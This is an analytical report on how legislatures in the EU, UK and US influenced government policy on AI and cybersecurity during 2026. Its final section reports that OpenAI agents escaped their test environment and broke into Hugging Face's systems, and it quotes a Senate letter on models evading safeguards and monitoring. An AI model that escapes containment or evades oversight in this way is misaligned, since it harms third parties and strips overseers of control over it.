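Renew then asked for a debate in the full Parliament, which was held on 19 May. Before the debate it made four demands, listed in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026): stronger cyber resilience, a European AI cybersecurity strategy, faster implementation of the EU's main cybersecurity directive (NIS2), and a large language model that complied with EU rules. In the debate, members of the EPP, S&D and The Left joined Renew in calling for a dedicated strategy. According to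 Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, again defended existing law but promised to present "a list of actions" in the coming weeks.

### What members asked for and what the Commission offered

Virkkunen presented the Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence to the Parliament on 7 July. It contains nine "key actions", most of them for the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The table compares the plan with the main demands from the two debates.

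| Demand | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| **A dedicated strategy on AI and cybersecurity** | EPP, S&D, Renew and The Left | A plan with nine actions but no new legislation |
| **Access to Mythos as soon as possible** | Markéta Gregorová (Greens) | Guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers can give Europeans access, with no duty to follow it |
| **Advice for companies** | Groothuis (Renew) | Guidance from ENISA, starting in the third quarter of 2026 |
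| **Certification of AI security tools** | Groothuis | No certification, but a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity |
| **Earlier application of the Cyber Resilience Act** | Schaldemose (S&D) | No change; the law applies in full from December 2027 |
| **Investment in European AI** | Most groups | Mainly existing programmes, and talks on a new investment fund |
| **No unsupervised access to models that can attack systems** | Elena Kountoura (The Left) | No new restriction |

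The Commission responded most fully to requests it could meet with guidance, testing and money it had largely planned already. It left out requests that needed a change in the law. It agreed with Renew that national governments should move faster on NIS2, but Virkkunen had already said much the same in May.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote that the Commission's plan offered little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. The Commission's best reply is that the AI Act already gave it stronger powers than anything in the plan, and that these would take effect within a month. But technology companies dispute whether the Act's rules apply before a model goes on sale. Bertuzzi also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far preferred to have AISI evaluate their models because it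 cannot regulate them.

### How much of this was Parliament's doing

The order of events is some evidence that members influenced the Commission. On 6 May its officials spoke only of implementing existing law, and 13 days later Virkkunen promised new actions. In between, members publicly told the Commission that its answer was inadequate, and Renew obtained a second debate.

However, the speeches of 19 May probably did not prompt a promise that Virkkunen made in the same debate. Commissioners usually arrive with a prepared text, so she had probably decided on the list beforehand. By early June the Commission was saying publicly that it was preparing an action plan, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission welcomes the new G7 cybersecurity declaration*.

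The Commission also had its own reasons to act. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reported that EU officials met Anthropic about Mythos on 15 April, three weeks before the committee debate. Six days later, the EU institutions' cyber response team published advice on how defenders should adapt to AI that finds software flaws. The Commission then spent weeks asking for access to the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Its officials were due in San Francisco for more talks on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), and Anthropic offered ENISA access soon afterwards.

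The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* attributes the Commission's plan to mounting pressure from member states and other EU institutions since April, and says that temporary US export controls on Anthropic's models made the matter more urgent. The US imposed those controls in June, and they are probably why the plan's guidance on access is to include emergency measures in case a foreign government cuts Europeans off from a model.

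The Commission does not credit the Parliament in its own account. Virkkunen said that the Commission had consulted member states, AI companies, industry and international partners (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The plan names the Parliament only as one of its addressees, but it cites a public letter from outside the EU institutions in support of one action, a "Grand Challenge" to develop AI that helps repair software flaws. This citation links the letter's request to the Commission's decision, and members of the Parliament can show no comparable link.

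The May debates may well have led the Commission to publish its plan sooner, or to publish a single plan on AI and cybersecurity instead of scattered measures, even though the official document does not mention any such influence. The Commission's drafts and internal correspondence could show whether they did. On the public evidence, Parliament was one of several sources of pressure, and the Commission would probably have produced something similar without the debates.

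The case for the working group is weaker still. The internal market committee held the debate of 6 May, and the full Parliament held those of 19 May and 7 July. Neither the press reports of the May debates nor the plan mentions the group. Some of its members were active outside the group, though. Benifei told the full Parliament that Europe needed "equivalent firepower" to Mythos, and Gregorová, who had joined the group at the start, demanded access to the model. What they learned in the group may have helped them, but they spoke for their parties.

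The committee got Anthropic to appear on 14 July, a week after the plan came out. It had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who belongs to both the committee and the working group, said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

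Members have had less success when they asked for new law. At the April meeting, Benifei criticised the Commission for withdrawing a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. He was still arguing for new liability rules in an October interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Other members called on the Commission to revive the directive, but the Commission defended the withdrawal in the full Parliament on 22 October. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so members could not revive the directive themselves.

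Members can check the action plan against specific deadlines. The Commission set a deadline of the end of 2026 for five of the nine actions, including the guidance on access, the testing platform and the first campaign to repair critical open-source software. The working group is used to following up on such deadlines. But its task is to monitor the AI Act, and much of the plan rests on separate cybersecurity laws, so its two parent committees would have to widen that task or leave checking the plan to others.

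## How recommendations become government action, or do not

Most groups that advise governments have trouble showing what they achieved, including the members of the European Parliament who called for a plan on AI and cybersecurity. To judge their claims, one has to know how a recommendation reached someone who could act on it, and what that person would have done without it.

### Five routes to the executive

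Some committees have a right to an answer from ministers. Any member can also write to a minister or agency. Legislators can make a recommendation law by adding it to a bill that has to pass, or use their control of public money to fund it. Ministers sometimes act before a group has recommended anything because they expect criticism if they don't. The table shows which groups can use each route.

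| Route | Informal groups | Task forces and working groups | Formal committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to reply** | No | Only if a parent committee adopts the report | Yes for UK select committees; US committees have no general right to a reply |
| **Direct correspondence** | Yes, but nobody has to answer | Yes, but nobody has to answer | Yes, and the committee can raise the matter again at a hearing |
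| **Clause in a bill that must pass** | Only through members who can amend the bill | The same, with the leaders' help if they want to give it | Yes, for the committee in charge of the bill |
| **Control of money** | Only by persuading members of the spending committees | The same | Yes for US appropriations committees; UK select committees can examine spending but not change it |
| **Expected criticism** | Weak, unless the group attracts publicity | Weak, unless the leaders or parent committee care about the subject | Stronger, because ministers know the committee will question them |

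British ministers accept by convention that they should answer a select committee's report within two months. If they are late, the committee can complain but cannot penalise them. US agencies have no similar duty to answer congressional reports, but by law they must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A caucus that cannot demand a reply itself can therefore get one by persuading a committee chair to request a GAO audit.

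The best-known "must-pass" bill is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the US armed forces and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A small provision that would never get its own vote on the House floor can become law as one of the hundreds in this bill, if the committees and party leaders handling the bill agree to include it.

### Uptake and influence

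Uptake is the share of a group's recommendations that the executive accepts or carries out. Influence is what the executive did that, without the group, it would have done later, differently or not at all.

Suppose a committee makes 20 recommendations and ministers accept 10, an uptake of 50 per cent. If officials had already planned six of those, the report could have prompted at most four, or 20 per cent of the total. It may have prompted fewer, because an auditor or an industry body may have been pressing for the same changes. The committee may also have had effects beyond its recommendations. For example, a question at a hearing might have led an official to check a system and repair it before the report came out.

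After a dispute over AI training and copyright, Parliament used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to require ministers to report on their progress. They published that report on 18 March 2026 and dropped their preferred opt-out for copyright holders, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In May they responded to a separate report on AI and copyright by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was pleased that the government's response "confirms what it set out in March".

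Ministers announced the change in March, before they accepted the committee's point in May, so the acceptance is no evidence that the committee changed their minds. Its inquiry may have helped before March, as one of several pressures on ministers. There is a stronger case that the clause in the Act affected the timing, because it obliged ministers to publish something.

### What Benton and Russell found

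The most useful figures on uptake come from Britain. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell traced what happened to the recommendations of seven House of Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010, and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. They published their main article, *Assessing the impact of parliamentary oversight committees*, in 2013.

Researchers funded by the Nuffield Foundation estimated that select committees produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in that period, according to the foundation's summary. These contained nearly 40,000 recommendations and conclusions, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government. Ministers accepted around 40 per cent of recommendations, and the government carried out a similar share. Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees* also gives the headline figure as about two fifths.

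Russell said that "many committee recommendations find their way into policy", contrary to some critics' belief that the government routinely ignored committee reports. But two of her other findings make the 40 per cent success rate less impressive as a measure of influence. Around 40 per cent of recommendations asked either for a small change or for the government to continue what it was doing, and a minister can accept a request to continue without doing anything. Only about a fifth concerned the government's flagship policies. Small requests succeeded more often than large ones, although about a third of the calls for significant change also succeeded.

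The recommendations a government accepts may differ from those it completes, because ministers can accept a proposal and let it lapse, or reject it and do much the same thing two years later under another name.

Benton and Russell also described several kinds of influence that a count of recommendations does not measure. Committees gather evidence that officials lack, draw attention to neglected subjects, and help to settle disputes between departments. They can also sway a close debate. In 2005 the government planned to exempt some pubs and clubs from an indoor smoking ban. The Commons Health Committee recommended dropping the exemptions, and MPs voted for a full ban the following February. Benton cited the committee's role as an example in the Nuffield Foundation's announcement of the findings.

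The phrase "generating fear" in the announcement's title refers to the last of the five routes. Officials who know that a committee may question them about a decision think beforehand about how they would defend it, and sometimes decide differently. This could be the committees' most important effect, but it is very hard to measure, because when it works the bad decision never happens. The evidence comes from interviews with insiders. Officials' accounts are stronger evidence than MPs' accounts, because MPs would like to believe that they have this effect.

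The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, based on more than 40 interviews about the 2010–15 parliament, found that committees' impact was hard to define and that governments gain little by giving them credit. As a result, MPs tend to overstate the committees' influence and ministers tend to play it down.

The figures also end in 2010, when MPs began to elect the chairs of most select committees and the committees became much more prominent. Press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012. Publicity may have made the government more anxious about criticism, but nobody has shown that it raised the share of recommendations ministers carry out.

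Denmark's parliament rejected a resolution calling for a Danish language model, but the proposal still influenced a consortium in the field. Although the resolution would count as a failure in a tally of adopted proposals, how much it mattered depends on whether the consortium's members would have done the same without it.

### The human rights committee's missing reply

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI on 14 September 2026, and the government was required to reply by 14 November. The committee has twelve members, six from each House, including Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians and one peer who belongs to no party. It began its inquiry in July 2025, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, including the minister for AI.

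Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The main recommendation is an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and organisations would have to disclose when they used AI in ways that significantly affect people. The committee also recommended banning AI that infers people's emotions or manipulates them below the level of awareness, and banning the development of very powerful systems that risk serious and widespread harm, including systems able to escape human control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

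The government did not respond by the deadline. Ten campaigners and researchers complained to the prime minister in a letter dated 17 November, which Open Rights Group published on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They wrote that the government had issued no response and that this gave them "little confidence" in its commitment to dealing with the risks. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Both organisations want the AI bill, so they are not neutral, but if the government had replied, it could disprove their account by publishing the response.

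The three-week delay is not a refusal, but the reorganisation of government departments is a weak excuse for it. The prime minister who took office in July moved AI policy into the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department, but the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, kept responsibility for the subject and gained the right to attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its report that this continuity should keep its evidence useful to him. Ministers may also not want to accept or reject an AI bill while they are still deciding what to do about frontier models.

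Narayan answered a shorter request much faster. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation, and Narayan replied within a week. He said that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, but had published a newspaper article on it. He enclosed a copy but made no commitment. A committee that wants to know one thing quickly may do better with a letter than with a report, but a minister can answer a letter without responding to 20 separate proposals.

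Even a favourable answer to the human rights committee would be hard to interpret. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, more than two years before the committee asked for a bill. Byrne's committee also called for legislation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, so the government's reply is due by 18 January 2027. If ministers announce a bill that month, both committees can say the government took their advice, but neither will be able to show that its recommendation made the difference.

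### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In the United States, the strongest case of advice becoming law is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. The commission began work in 2019 with two senators, two representatives, four senior executive branch officials and six outside experts. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative from Wisconsin, chaired it.

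The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, then drafted legislative text for many of them for committees to use. Three commissioners, King, Gallagher and Jim Langevin, belonged to the armed services committees that write the defence bill, so they could put the commission's clauses forward themselves. Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military cyber operations.

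About two dozen of the recommendations went into the defence act for 2021. One clause created a national cyber director, a Senate-confirmed White House official who coordinates cyber policy across government. Another let the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) obtain customer details from internet providers so that it could warn the owners of vulnerable systems. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021 with the required two-thirds majorities. A separate bill about a White House office would have struggled to attract that much support.

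The government adopted the commission's recommendation for a cyber director, and there is good evidence that the recommendation influenced the decision. The White House had abolished a similar post in 2018 and was not about to create one on its own. CyberScoop credits the commission's suggestions with leading to the new office. Langevin had been proposing something similar for years, so the idea was not entirely the commission's own. The commission added support from both parties, agreed wording and a place in a bill that was going to pass.

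The 2021 act also called for yearly progress reviews. After the commission closed, a successor project, CSC 2.0, continued them. MeriTalk describes the project as led by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) gives the results for all five years as percentages, which the table converts into numbers of the original 82 recommendations.

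| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Little progress or serious barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 18 (22%) | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| **2022** | 25 (30.5%) | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| **2023** | 33 (40.2%) | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| **2024** | 39 (47.6%) | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| **2025** | 29 (35.4%) | 28 | 14 | 11 |

By September 2024 the government had fully or nearly implemented about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations, according to *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024). A year later the number fully implemented had fallen by ten, the first reversal since the reviews began. Ma blamed cuts to staff and budgets, the loss of cyber diplomacy and science programmes, and the lack of stable leadership at several agencies. For example, the Biden administration had re-established a centre to bring together intelligence on cyber threats, as the commission wanted,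 but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it would close. The closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure.

These scores need some care, since CSC 2.0 exists to promote the recommendations it grades. It counts one as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken "other definitive action", whether or not the measure has made any system safer. It also doesn't try to separate what the commission caused from what the government would have done anyway. Ma's summary of a longer list, which adds recommendations from later papers, overstates the result. She writes that more than three quarters of the 116 recommendations are implemented or nearly so, but her own figures give 79, or 68 per cent.

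The fall in 2025 is still useful evidence, because the same project had reported steady gains for four years and had no obvious reason to report a false decline. A president can close a centre that an earlier administration set up, but needs Congress to abolish a post that exists in law. The cyber director's office, which exists in law, survived, and the Senate confirmed its third director, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025.

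Two of the commission's recommendations were for Congress itself. The commission wanted each chamber to have a single committee on cybersecurity and Congress to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress scientific advice. Congress has done neither. Ma found "no appetite" in Congress for the single committees, which would have taken power from several existing ones. Legislators were more willing to reorganise the executive.

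### Control of money

A law can create an office without giving it enough money or staff to do its work. In the US, the defence act authorises programmes, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. Congress can use those bills to carry out a recommendation, or to protect programmes that came from earlier recommendations when a president wants to cut them.

The commission had recommended strengthening CISA. For the 2026 financial year, the White House instead proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee rejected most of the budget cut, approving $2.7 billion, a reduction of 5 per cent, but it had less control over what the administration did next. Ma writes that the homeland security secretary let several contracts lapse, which shrank the agency's technical work, and that by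 October 2025 CISA could already do less than before.

In June 2026, CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people after a year of layoffs and buyouts, according to *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Yet the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). In October, CISA published a strategy with a yearlong timetable for reviewing its services and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

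That timetable gives legislators dates on which to ask what the agency can still do, and they are likely to ask. Writing after the midterm elections in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, Starks (2026) expected the new Democratic majorities to oversee the cuts aggressively. Democrats will also lead the appropriations committees from January. A caucus has no budget powers of its own, so one that cares about CISA's work on AI has to persuade members of those committees.

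British committees have less control over spending. Only the government can propose public spending, and the Commons can approve, reduce or reject the request but not increase it. A select committee can show that AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre has too little money for its task, but it cannot increase the budget.

### The letter on AI-discovered vulnerabilities

On 13 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 35 members of the House wrote to Cairncross about the many software flaws that such models were finding. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, signed first. The 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats who signed included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had led the House AI task force, and the three members who founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that November.

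The members were worried less about finding flaws than about fixing them. They noted that more than 99 per cent of those Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model. They made seven requests, asking Cairncross to:

- plan how agencies, software makers and volunteer maintainers would receive large numbers of AI-generated reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first;
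- identify the pieces of software on which many other systems depend, without publishing a target list for attackers;
- help operators of critical infrastructure to test and install repairs, especially on old systems;
- decide who should see sensitive findings, such as working attack code;
- set up a voluntary scheme through which AI developers would give vetted defenders early access to their models;
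- watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, and brief Congress when one affects national security;
- report any legal barriers that Congress would have to remove, including antitrust and liability law.

This letter is much more usable than most letters to government. It named CISA as the lead agency for coordinating repairs, gave the Commerce Department's standards and testing bodies the job of evaluating models, and asked the White House budget office to help with coordination. It also set deadlines of 30 days (12 June) for a briefing to congressional staff and 45 days (27 June) for a written answer.

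Cairncross's office does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, though it may have briefed staff in private, as the members asked. The president's executive order of 2 June came less than three weeks after the letter, and its classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities resembles part of the letter's sixth request. But the letter referred to agencies' existing work on model evaluations, and White House staff had probably begun the order before the letter arrived. On the public evidence, the government took up part of the members' advice at best, and there is little reason to think the letter influenced the order.

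Even if Cairncross, the letter's addressee, had agreed with all seven requests, he also lacked the means to carry out several of them. Ma had found the previous autumn that the cyber director's office was good at bringing agencies together but could not enforce decisions across government. It could review agencies' cyber budgets but not redirect the money. CISA, which was supposed to lead the repairs, had just been through a year of cuts.

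The signatories could have taken other routes, such as asking for a provision in the annual defence bill requiring a plan by a fixed date. Such a provision would have made the plan a legal duty, but it would have needed the support of the armed services committees, and probably of the other committees that share responsibility for CISA and the Commerce Department. A letter needs only signatures, so it is the quickest way for a cross-party group to put detailed demands on record.

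### Which recommendations governments accept

People who advise parliaments often say a good recommendation is specific and cheap, names someone to carry it out, and includes a plan to check progress. The evidence for these four features varies widely.

The evidence is strongest for keeping requests small, and it comes from Benton and Russell's study. Ministers are also more likely to accept the weaker recommendations of committees that review how existing laws have worked, and some of these committees seem to have weakened their proposals to get more of them accepted. A high rate of uptake may therefore mean that a committee asked for very little. The human rights committee asked for a new law, a new regulator and several bans, and it would be unfair to rank it below a committee that had one minor request accepted. Small requests probably succeed partly because they cost less, but even a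 cheap proposal can offend a powerful department.

Specific wording probably helped the Solarium Commission, because drafting the clauses in advance removed one reason for delay. But the commission also had members on the right committees and a defence bill that could carry its proposals, so it is unclear how much the drafting mattered. Vague recommendations, like some of the House AI task force's, can be accepted more often, because accepting one commits a minister to almost nothing. Specific recommendations are easier to refuse, but they let people check later whether the government did what it said.

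Making a named minister or agency responsible for a recommendation has had mixed results. In March 2026 a committee of the Austrian parliament discussed a resolution to make creating harmful deepfakes a crime, as well as distributing them. The resolution went to two named ministries, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union expected changes to the criminal code to follow. The House members also named agencies for most of their requests, without any visible result. The human rights committee got no reply on time, even though a single minister with a seat at Cabinet was responsible for AI. Naming someone makes it clear whom to blame for inaction, but that person also needs the authority, the money and a reason to act.

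Follow-up is the hardest of the four to judge. The number of Solarium recommendations in force rose in each of the first four yearly reviews and fell in the fifth, although the reviewers were checking just as closely. There is also no similar commission without yearly reviews to compare it with. The reviews revealed the losses of 2025 and gave members of Congress a list of what to restore, though they did not prevent those losses. An informal group could do the same for an AI report with little effort, by asking the responsible department every six months which promises it had kept and publishing the answers next to the original recommendations.

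## One incident followed through London and Washington

Dates can rule out some claims of influence, because a government cannot have acted on advice it had not yet received. Responses to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the online AI repository, can be checked this way in both the UK and the US. By mid-October, legislatures and governments in both countries had responded, sometimes within a day of each other.

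### The breach and the companies' disclosures

In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to a Fortune (2026) timeline based on Hugging Face's account. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, but together the actions gradually opened a way in.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but not whose agent it was.

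OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach. Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI, and no legislator or regulator had a visible part in bringing it to light.

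OpenAI published a fuller account in a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The agents had also reached systems at other outside organisations. The incident was larger and more foreseeable than the information public in July had suggested.

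The report came two days after the deadline that Greg Casar and his House colleagues had set for answers to their 23 questions. Their letter may have led OpenAI to publish sooner. But OpenAI also had to satisfy its lawyers, its customers and the company whose systems it had broken into, and it would probably have published something similar without the letter.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer, which Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, mentioned to the Commons on 7 September. By October two US senators were writing that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, covers models that escaped test environments, got round safeguards, evaded monitoring or took "other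 unexpected actions", which is a very broad category. The figure counts cases under examination, so it does not show how many caused damage, and the quoted passage does not divide them between the two companies.

### London in September

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons technology committee, sent Narayan her four questions about the breach on Friday 4 September, eight weeks after the attack began. The Commons normally spends August in recess, which explains much of the delay. In the letter, which the House of Commons released, she asked for a reply by 18 September and told him she intended to publish it.

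Narayan made his first statement on the following Monday. The email sent on Friday is unlikely to have prompted it, because departments usually have to agree a ministerial statement among themselves before the House receives it. Onwurah and Narayan were more likely using the same early opportunity to deal with a subject that had built up over the summer.

Narayan may have told Onwurah more by letter, but his second statement, on 12 October, dealt with only part of what she had asked. She wanted to know what the breach implied for Britain's approach to AI safety. He wrote that government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, but did not mention OpenAI or Hugging Face. He said ministers were considering changes to reporting requirements. She had also asked what the government had discussed with developers about containing their models, and how much confidence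 it had in their tests. He described talks with them about AISI's access to models, but gave no opinion of the companies' own testing and did not say whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### The statement of 12 October

The second statement was the government's most detailed public response to the summer's incidents. In it, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, made these announcements:

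- AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, and was already testing the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, starting with the systems at highest risk.
- Officials were drawing up plans for what government should do when AI agents cause serious harm.
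- Ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example by having organisations identify and report near misses.
- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify AI companies' claims.
- The Security Minister would set out the wider approach in a National Cyber Action Plan, including what the government expected of businesses.

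Narayan also described an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, that reports directly to the prime minister and leads the government's wider work on AI.

The first two items built on work already under way. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Narayan did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were. Even so, the result compares well with the 6 per cent of flaws reported by Anthropic that software makers had fixed by June. A department can repair its own code without waiting for anyone else, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

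The other items were less definite. Near the beginning, Narayan promised action to "establish a specialist capability" for responding to major incidents involving AI agents, but further down he described this as "first steps" towards plans. He gave no date for completing the plans and no budget for any of the six items. In six months, a member could ask whether the hardening programme had reached more departments, but would struggle to show that ministers had failed to "explore" or "consider" something.

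Narayan made the announcement in a written statement, which also limited scrutiny. After an oral statement, he would have had to take questions in the chamber. Baroness Twycross, a minister, issued the same text in the Lords.

### The business committee's inquiry

MPs could question officials the next day, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its session on AI safety. AISI and senior government officials were the last of three panels, after the former employees and the four companies. The officials admitted that ministers had not decided how or when to act. This is consistent with the statement, which consisted mostly of intentions to draw up plans.

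On 14 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced that the session had opened a long-term inquiry. The reasons it gave were a week of public argument over AI safety, new evidence from whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security figures. The announcement does not mention Hugging Face. By October the breach had become part of a larger public controversy, which makes it harder to tell what anyone was responding to.

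The inquiry has no fixed end. The committee plans to ask separate questions as issues come up, rather than issue a single call for written evidence, and to time its work to inform decisions by government, regulators and companies. One of its first jobs was to compare the protections proposed for the cyber bill with what it heard about companies' safety testing and incident reporting. Ministers had raised the possibility of changing the bill in this way two days earlier, so the committee was reacting to the government.

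*Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, came out on 18 November. Five weeks from hearing to report is fast for a select committee, but the report appeared 37 days after Narayan's statement, too late to influence it. The government has until 18 January 2027 to reply, more than six months after the breach.

### Washington's bill and the president's order

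Congress moved sooner. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill to deal with AI systems that get out of control. According to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. This is presumably the bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were still promoting in September. Members of Congress can introduce a bill without the agreement of the executive or their own leaders, so its quick introduction is little evidence that it will become law.

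The president's main public response came on 29 September, with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order mainly changes a name, although its title suggests a policy on advanced AI. Federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the older terms where the rule applies. The justification is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence.

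According to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order does not change the wording of existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. For now, "super intelligence" covers everything that a 2020 law already defines as AI, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. The directives Wiley describes all concern terms and definitions, and none would have required OpenAI to contain its agents better or to tell anyone sooner.

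Trump had tried out the name in a speech to the United Nations a week earlier. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of the more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence". The order refers to no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order does give Congress one role, which is to receive a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the wording. He was also to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing one. The order does not give members a say in the drafting, but they can amend or ignore the proposal because only Congress can change the statute.

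That power could matter more than the renaming. Wiley points out that a new definition could affect several other laws, including those behind NIST's work on AI standards and federal research programmes. A narrower definition might take some systems out of their scope, so the committees that handle those laws have reason to read the draft closely. In the meantime, a congressional aide requesting an agency's documents on AI would be wise to request those on "SI" too.

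### A voluntary accord and a task force

Along with the order, the White House presented a voluntary accord, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, under which the companies would in effect police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A headline quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) called the accord "morally binding", which leaves Congress nothing to enforce. Nextgov, which published Robles's article, reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had accessed federal data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

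On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, a list that did not include Congress.

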